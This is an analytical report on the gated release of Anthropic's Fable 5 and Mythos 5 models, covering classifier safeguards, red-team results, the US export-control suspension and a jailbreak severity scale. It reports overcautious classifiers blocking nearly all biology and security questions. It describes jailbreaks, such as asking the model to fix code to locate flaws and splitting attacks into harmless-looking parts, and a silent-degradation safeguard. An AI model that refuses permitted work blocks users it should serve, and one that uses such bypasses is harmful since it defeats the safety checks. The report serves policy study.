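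Tests may also understate what a model can do. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' results and thinks it slightly underestimated those models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the real danger comes from the whole system, including the tools and the software that directs the model. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and benefits from alarm, but skilled attackers do build such systems. The report also cites an espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely by itself in autumn 2025, months before anyone had Mythos Preview.

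The lag probably depends on the target. Open-weight models may take longer than the benchmarks suggest to become as dangerous to a well-defended company as Mythos Preview was. Small, neglected networks are more like the simulated ones, and an attacker can keep trying them with a cheap model until it gets in.

### Whether existing models could find the same flaws

In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did as well with more help from its user. In June, Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found software flaws better than other models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a policy institute that considers Mythos Preview a national security risk, also says that models showed sophisticated hacking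 skills throughout 2025.

The most direct evidence comes from AISLE, the start-up that had found an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic reported it. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave code from Anthropic's published examples to eight other models, some of them small. All eight spotted a memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Another company, Vidoc Security, ran a similar study with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

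The argument runs together three different skills:

- recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that someone has already picked out;
- finding the flaw unaided in a large program;
- turning the flaw into a working exploit.

AISLE's experiment tested the first. Fort had already done the searching by choosing which code to show the models.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because anyone can split a program into pieces and give each one to a cheap model. The difficulty is the number of false alarms. If a program has 50,000 pieces and the model wrongly flags one in a hundred, its user has about 500 false reports to check. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in discovery was that it raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could confirm a flaw by exploiting it. It was also better at judging which flaws were serious. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also reported that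 it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

Specialists were finding real software flaws without Claude Mythos Preview. AISLE says it has reported 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and five in curl since it began its AI-assisted search in mid-2025. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

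Open-weight models could do some of this work too. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at detecting a common website flaw that lets one user open another's records. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that open-weight models had not caught up with Mythos Preview's most consequential abilities.

Schneier was right that Mythos Preview had no monopoly on finding flaws, but went too far in denying that it was any better. AISI's comparison with GPT-5.5 can't settle the question because it used small, self-contained targets and an early version of Mythos Preview. CAISI's scores show a large difference between the models at building exploits.

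Withholding the model could therefore do little to stop attackers from finding flaws, but it could slow them in turning flaws into attacks. That delay had some value even if other models were equally good at finding flaws, because an attacker who learns of a flaw from its patch still needs an exploit.

### Which routes withholding closed

Withholding Mythos Preview did not stop other developers from training their own models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 so soon after Anthropic's announcement that it must have done most of the work beforehand.

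Withholding did block distillation, and there is evidence that developers attempt distillation on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said they were after general skills such as coding and tool use. The accusation does not establish how much their models improved as a result.

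The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's uneven results. The model came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular general benchmarks but was poor at exploits. A developer that relied on copying American models' answers would get this pattern if American companies blocked the dangerous answers but not the ordinary ones.

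But Kimi K3 also lagged far behind in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. American companies don't block mathematical answers, so a lack of material to copy cannot explain that weakness. The popular benchmarks may have made Kimi K3 look stronger than it was. About three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at network attacks. The test results don't show whether Moonshot achieved this through its own training, distillation from models on public sale, or both.

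Even if distillation matters a great deal, withholding Mythos Preview delayed it only briefly. For 63 days, rivals could not openly buy answers from a Mythos-class model, though for most of that time they could buy answers from GPT-5.5. After the 63 days, they could try to distil Fable 5, which Anthropic released with a classifier meant to prevent distillation.

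## Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: one model released at two levels of access

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two products built on a newer model of the same class. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which came with classifiers meant to block access to its strongest hacking and biology skills. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Project Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity blocks lifted. Anthropic explains in their system card that the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

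The new model was at least as dangerous as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back. On tests of exploit development, Mythos 5 scored modestly ahead of Mythos Preview and far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's best model on general sale. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model.

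The new safeguards covered so much that they didn't need to be precise, which probably explains most of the turnaround. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. A classifier that recognises biology is much easier to build than one that can tell a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon. Anthropic accepted that the easier classifier would block many harmless questions.

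### What happens to a request

Anthropic has described the cybersecurity safeguards in most detail for Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5 in September. A request passes through these steps:

1. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity.
2. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block the exchange.
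3. If it blocks the exchange, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.
4. Anthropic normally stores the traffic for 30 days, so that it can look for misuse that the classifiers missed.

To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then ran automated attacks against the system and added them to the training data. It focused mostly on long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself, because these would let one person do harm on a large scale.

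Falling back to Opus 4.8 is more useful to an honest customer than a refusal, since Opus 4.8 can do much of the same work. It also limits what a dishonest customer gains, because they could already have bought access to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, developers who connect their own software to the model have to set up the fallback themselves.

### What the classifiers covered at launch

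The cybersecurity classifier blocked exploit writing and other stages of an attack, such as surveying a network and moving from one machine to the next. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports an example of what Anthropic wanted to keep from the public. In recent testing, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. At launch the classifier also blocked searches for unknown flaws, which Anthropic had earlier classed as mostly harmless and had not planned to block.

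The classifier for biology and chemistry was a bigger change. Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 handed over most requests in either subject. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it made the change because it was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems.

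One of its tests used adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished candidates so the models could not look up the answers. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, beat specialised protein models. The result is a warning that this skill could become dangerous as it improves, but it doesn't show that the model could design a dangerous virus, because shell assembly is the easiest trait to predict in this setting.

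Anthropic defines two levels of risk from chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but found the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

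A third classifier looked for attempts to distil the model. Flagged customers get answers from Opus 4.8 instead, so they can copy only the weaker model's output. This classifier is the hardest of the three to assess because the launch announcement gives no test results for it.

### Who tested the safeguards, and what they found

| Test at launch | Who carried it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Anthropic | Fable 5 made no progress |
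| Automated attacker with 400 turns per task | Anthropic | More resistant than its earlier public models |
| Bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | Outside participants, in a scheme Anthropic ran | No universal jailbreak |
| Long hacking tasks | Outside testing organisations engaged by Anthropic | No universal jailbreak |
| Brief initial test | AISI | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | An unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 complied with none |
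| Early usage data | Anthropic | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |

The bug bounty is the most quoted test, but its 1,000 hours are about what one person works in six months. Once a model is on sale, thousands of people can try to break it, and criminals will have good reason to persist if they could profit. AISI's partial success in a short period is therefore more worrying than the bounty is reassuring. The result for single requests is the least informative about serious attackers, who would not stop after one try.

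Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could notice an attacker before the attacks became widespread. Soon after release, a reported jailbreak led to US export controls and a suspension in June, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

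### Legitimate work that the classifiers blocked

The 5% figure is an average over all users, and the rate was much higher for people working in the blocked fields. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from two independent testers. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, so biologists and security engineers in effect paid twice the price of Opus 4.8 for answers from Opus 4.8.

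A classifier this broad flags far more honest users than malicious ones. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier flags 5% of sessions, it flags 500 of the 10,000, and at least 499 of those belong to people who mean no harm. Some of these people are doing work that Anthropic intended to block because an attacker might ask for the same thing. The rest have asked about something harmless that resembles that work.

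*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked ordinary questions so often that it became a running joke. One observer said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users also reported that sessions on harmless work stopped partway through, which is a more serious fault in a model sold for long tasks.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the trade. He argued that Anthropic would not have sold the model without safeguards, so the alternative to Fable 5 was Opus, and customers who complain of getting Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have got it all the time. He is right about most customers, who gained a better model and lost nothing. A biologist who needed the new abilities still lacked them, but was no worse off than if Anthropic had withheld the model.

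### The cost in privacy

A classifier can miss an attack if each request looks harmless by itself. Stored traffic lets Anthropic look for patterns across many requests and study new jailbreaks. The company therefore required all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that reach them through another company's cloud service. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

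Retention applies to every customer's sessions, including the 95% in which no classifier intervenes. A law firm or hospital may have promised its clients or patients that no outsider will keep their records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now "adjacent concepts".

Anthropic later relaxed its data retention requirement somewhat. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the stored data on the customer's cloud infrastructure. Automated checks run on the data there, and by default the customer's staff carry out any human review. Over 100 companies helped develop the system. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model without data retention.

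This solves the privacy problem for large companies, but it makes past misuse harder to find. During the interim, if Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it has no stored traffic from these customers to search. Under the new system, the first people to review a suspicious conversation may be colleagues of the person who wrote it. The risk is probably small for an established bank, if Anthropic is careful about which customers are eligible. The classifiers still block requests as they arrive under both arrangements.

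### Whom the developer trusts

A security company or laboratory can use the full model only with Anthropic's approval. At launch, only the organisations already in Project Glasswing had access. Anthropic said it would open a wider programme for security teams in consultation with the US government, but Penn told Axios that there was no clear timeline.

Biologists waited longer for access. In June, Anthropic expected to start giving a few researchers the model within weeks, with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed and its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. By 1 September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program and was still preparing to open applications to scientists more widely. At that time, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the version without the full set of blocks, so a European hospital could not get access however trustworthy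 it was.

Separating the two fields is sensible, because a vaccine laboratory does not need a tool for breaking into networks and a bank's security team does not need help with virology. Anyone who steals an account from either one gets only part of what the model can do.

A fourth safeguard, against using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models, shows how much customers depend on the gatekeeper's good faith. It covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but it also has a commercial interest in slowing its rivals.

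At first this safeguard operated without notifying the user. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), said that Fable 5 would give less effective help with such requests instead of handing them to another model. For example, Anthropic's system might rewrite the prompt or adjust the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

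Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. The share of traffic affected was tiny, but a customer who doesn't know that a safeguard has been triggered cannot complain, apply for an exemption or use another product. Visible fallbacks give outsiders at least some way to check how a developer uses its power.

### Narrower blocks from August to November

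Anthropic spent the summer making the biology classifier more precise. The classifier works from a written set of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. The company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked biologists and other experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes.

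In testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, now Opus 5. If the classifier still caught nearly everything it was meant to catch, more than four in five of the earlier biology fallbacks were for questions Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer. Two months of work removed most of these, which suggests that the broad classifier was a reasonable temporary measure.

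Anthropic changed its cybersecurity safeguards next, in September, with Fable 5.1. Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now let the public search source code for vulnerabilities. It continued to block exploit writing, penetration testing (trial break-ins to check a system's defences) and searches of compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Attackers often have to work from compiled programs because they lack the source code, which defenders usually have.

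Anthropic's own tests, with safeguards off, show why it made sense to allow the search for flaws but not the writing of exploits:

| Model | Trials in which it found a flaw in open-source software | Flaws it turned into full control of the program's flow | Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

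The Firefox test again left out the browser's sandbox. The three models were equally good at finding flaws, and Anthropic had already allowed the public to search source code with Opus 5 in July. Blocking the same searches on Fable therefore kept nothing from attackers, but it hindered programmers checking their own work. The Mythos models were better at exploiting the flaws they found, and Anthropic still kept that ability from the public.

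More defenders also got some use of the unrestricted model without an account for it when Mythos 5.1 began powering Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, in September. Customers see the flaws it finds and the repairs it proposes, but can't direct the model to attack something. This gives a customer that only wants to fix its own software much of the benefit of trusted access, with less risk if someone steals a password.

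Fable 5.1 also made distillation harder by blocking a publicly known method of extracting the model's reasoning. The change applied first to new developer accounts, to give existing customers time to adapt their software. Anyone who already had an account could therefore keep using the method to copy the model for a while.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again with two levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model and says the company had recently expanded its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Security teams could now apply for Mythos 5.2 directly.

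### How well the gate has held

The best evidence after the launch comes from outside tests of Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers split an attack into parts that each looked defensive or educational. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only after a second, weaker model supplied the decisive steps.

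Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results alone, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. It offered this as an expectation, not a test result.

Two other companies had less success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker, which got useful information from 2 of 200 questions and no working exploits from a separate set of 24 tasks.

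On the basis of this work, Anthropic reported in September that it had found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. A skilled group could therefore do considerable harm with a difficult technique that it kept to itself, even if that technique was not rated critical.

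No serious attack using Fable's blocked abilities appears to have come to light by early December. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked misuse of its models that could have supported biological weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). A blocked attempt is evidence that the danger is real and that the safeguards sometimes work, but it doesn't show how many attempts Anthropic missed. A victim of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attacker used.

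The biology results for Mythos 5.2, the newest model, make gating access more important. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two research problems with a 16-hour limit. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to repeat unaided, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the second danger level, but wanted to know what result would have shown that it had.

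### Which abilities stayed scarce

When Fable 5 went on sale, the public gained a Mythos-class model for programming, finance and most other work, but almost no new hacking capability. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers intervened on every cybersecurity evaluation, so Fable 5.1's results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, which was much weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits. An attacker who wanted the stronger hacking capability had to get past the classifiers, steal a vetted user's account or find another supplier.

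The classifiers can be useful without stopping everyone. A criminal who must spend weeks on a jailbreak, and may lose it when Anthropic notices, will attack fewer targets than one who can just ask the model for help. An opportunist with little skill may give up. A well-funded intelligence agency is more likely to succeed, and the safeguards protect less against it than withholding did, because a withheld model has no public accounts for the agency to start from.

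The arrangement also depends on having a safe model to fall back on. In November, Fable 5.2 still passed cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had released two newer Opus models. The newest, Opus 5.5, scored 68% on a test of simulated cyberattacks with its safeguards off, compared with 62% for September's Mythos 5.1. A cheaper model now had an ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users, so it needed safeguards of its own. As ordinary models improve, Anthropic will have to put more of its products behind classifiers or give the public abilities it once restricted.

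Other developers can make a capability widely available even if Anthropic restricts access to its own model. After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, Anthropic's restrictions did little to protect small, poorly defended networks. AISI had not tested Kimi on exploit development, so the restrictions may still have kept that skill scarce.

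## The US government's suspension of Fable 5 and its return behind a tighter gate

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra classifier, which made public access more tightly gated than it had been at release.

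| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
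| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The order and the shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

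In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access to it. US export rules treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

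Lutnick may have intended the nationality rule as a legal route to a full withdrawal rather than as a workable gate. According to a reporter's post on Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the rule meant the company could not offer the model, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of it. The researchers asked several Claude models to review code for security issues, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to fix the code instead, it did. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into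 scripts for testing the repairs.

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could locate flaws by asking the model to fix them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, and both Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the test.

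The researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find, so the comparison doesn't show what Fable 5 would have produced if given the same request on harder code. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, addressed this in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole core of the Linux operating system and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He said only the restricted Mythos models could turn such findings into complete automated attacks.

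Moussouris considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work and thought Anthropic could not remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. Kahn (2026) accepts in *‘Fix this code’* that the technique could be somewhat useful to attackers but notes that it did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities.

### The government's reasons

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), drawing on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick named a danger but offered no evidence for it.

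In fuller explanations outside the letter, officials objected to Anthropic's response at least as much as to the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Sacks called the controls reluctant and rejected Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, since it gave access to what he considered a cyberweapon. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Another source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

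The government also reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would have been a much stronger reason to act. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

The officials' best answer to Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is that a jailbreak of Opus 4.8 can expose only what Opus 4.8 can do, whereas a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards might grow until it exposes a Mythos-class model. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That risk is a good reason to investigate quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone had widened the hole.

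Officials had also let more worrying results pass. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April. AISI had a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges within hours, and had extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic reported that result in the model's system card. According to Axios's source close to the company, Anthropic had also told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected.

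In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said the department's assessments came from CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers approved of the original safeguards, which the order had treated as inadequate.

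### What 19 days offline added

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was wrong that Anthropic could not fix the behaviour, at least for the exact technique in the report, but right that a fix would weaken the model for defenders.

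A 99% block rate is less protection than it sounds against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic might close the account after a run of blocked requests. Anthropic also says what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs. But the 99% figure covers only one published technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

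The 19-day shutdown was a precaution against an attack that nobody had demonstrated. It stopped people from using the technique, or an improved version of it, while Anthropic built the classifier. It did almost nothing to prevent people from finding the flaws in the report, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still on sale and could find them too. Its benefit for harder flaws is unknown.

Anthropic could probably have gotten most of that protection by temporarily blocking more requests. For a few weeks, it could have routed every request that looked like security-related code repair to Opus 4.8, then narrowed the block, as it did with biology. Programmers would have complained, but everyone else could have kept working. CNAS proposes a range of such responses, from patching a jailbreak, through correcting the safeguards more broadly and checking users' identities, to cutting off public access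 in the worst cases.

The shutdown is easier to defend as leverage. On 12 June Anthropic considered the finding too minor to justify withdrawing the model. By the end of the month it had blocked the technique and promised the government much more access to its work. It might not have done either so quickly if it hadn't lost its best product. But the government might have achieved the same result by threatening a shutdown, with a deadline of a few days and a clear statement of what needed fixing.

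Withdrawing Mythos 5 is harder to justify. Its users already had the model without the cybersecurity blocks, so a way around those blocks gave them nothing new. Controls on Mythos 5 could have reduced the risk of a stolen account or a disloyal employee, a reasonable worry after outsiders got into Mythos Preview in April, but the Amazon report was not evidence of either.

Anthropic's later decisions also suggest that the danger was small. In September, less than three months after the shutdown, it released Fable 5.1, which customers could openly ask for most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a workaround to get.

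### What defenders and customers lost

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". This was truer of Mythos 5 than of Fable 5. Fable 5 already passed most security requests to Opus 4.8, which never went offline, so security teams mainly lost Fable 5's help with writing and repairing ordinary code. The Project Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 lost a tool that could test their systems as an attacker would.

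Some partners lost access for longer than others. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the remaining partners, including those abroad.

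Ordinary customers lost access to Fable 5 for every purpose, including those unrelated to security. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. Businesses that had connected it to their own software faced further work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, recommends tracing every internal tool that might call the models, checking which foreign staff could access them, and reviewing any replacement before switching to it. The disruption would have been far worse a year after release. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before.

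The damage to trust may last longer than the disruption. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Foreign customers who want models that Washington can't cut off have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight ones, some of which have very weak safeguards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being candid with the government. That would weaken gating in particular, because a developer can fix a jailbreak only after hearing about it.

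Moussouris returned to the subject in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, arguing that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and so must use a weaker model when the new classifier blocks their work. Moussouris also says attackers kept using GPT-5.5 and other capable models during the shutdown. The post gives no data on this, but Anthropic's test of weaker models makes it plausible.

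### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was about words. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and Sacks called it serious, and the industry had no agreed way to decide between them. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners. Ratings run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four measures determine the rating:

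| Measure | What it asks | The technique in the Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No gain on the flaws in the report, according to Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of task does it work? | Several flaws, with one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack? | An easy request, followed by several manual steps |
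| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn it? | Very easily: a programmer might type it by chance |

The scorer adds up the four results unless the capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique therefore gets a CJS-0, however easy it was to discover.

The whole rating depends on the first measure. If officials believed that the technique gave attackers even slightly more than Opus 4.8 did, the other three measures would also count, and the technique would score badly on discoverability. The draft also lets scorers raise a rating, but never lower it, for example if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon. Moussouris's argument that the behaviour was impossible to remove would then count against Anthropic.

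Capability gain also changes over time. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been a major gain for attackers. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single old bug, but if rivals keep releasing stronger models with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable will get ever lower ratings while attackers become more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues saw the same problem with judging open models only against one another.

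A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models also has a reason to find no capability gain. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would reproduce each jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. CNAS also proposes rating depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft doesn't measure depth separately, and adding it would be useful because Mythos-class models stand out most on long attacks.

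### Who should be able to recall a model

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that sought developers' cooperation instead. It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The NSA's director decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. According to Moussouris, the White House had launched the clearinghouse by July.

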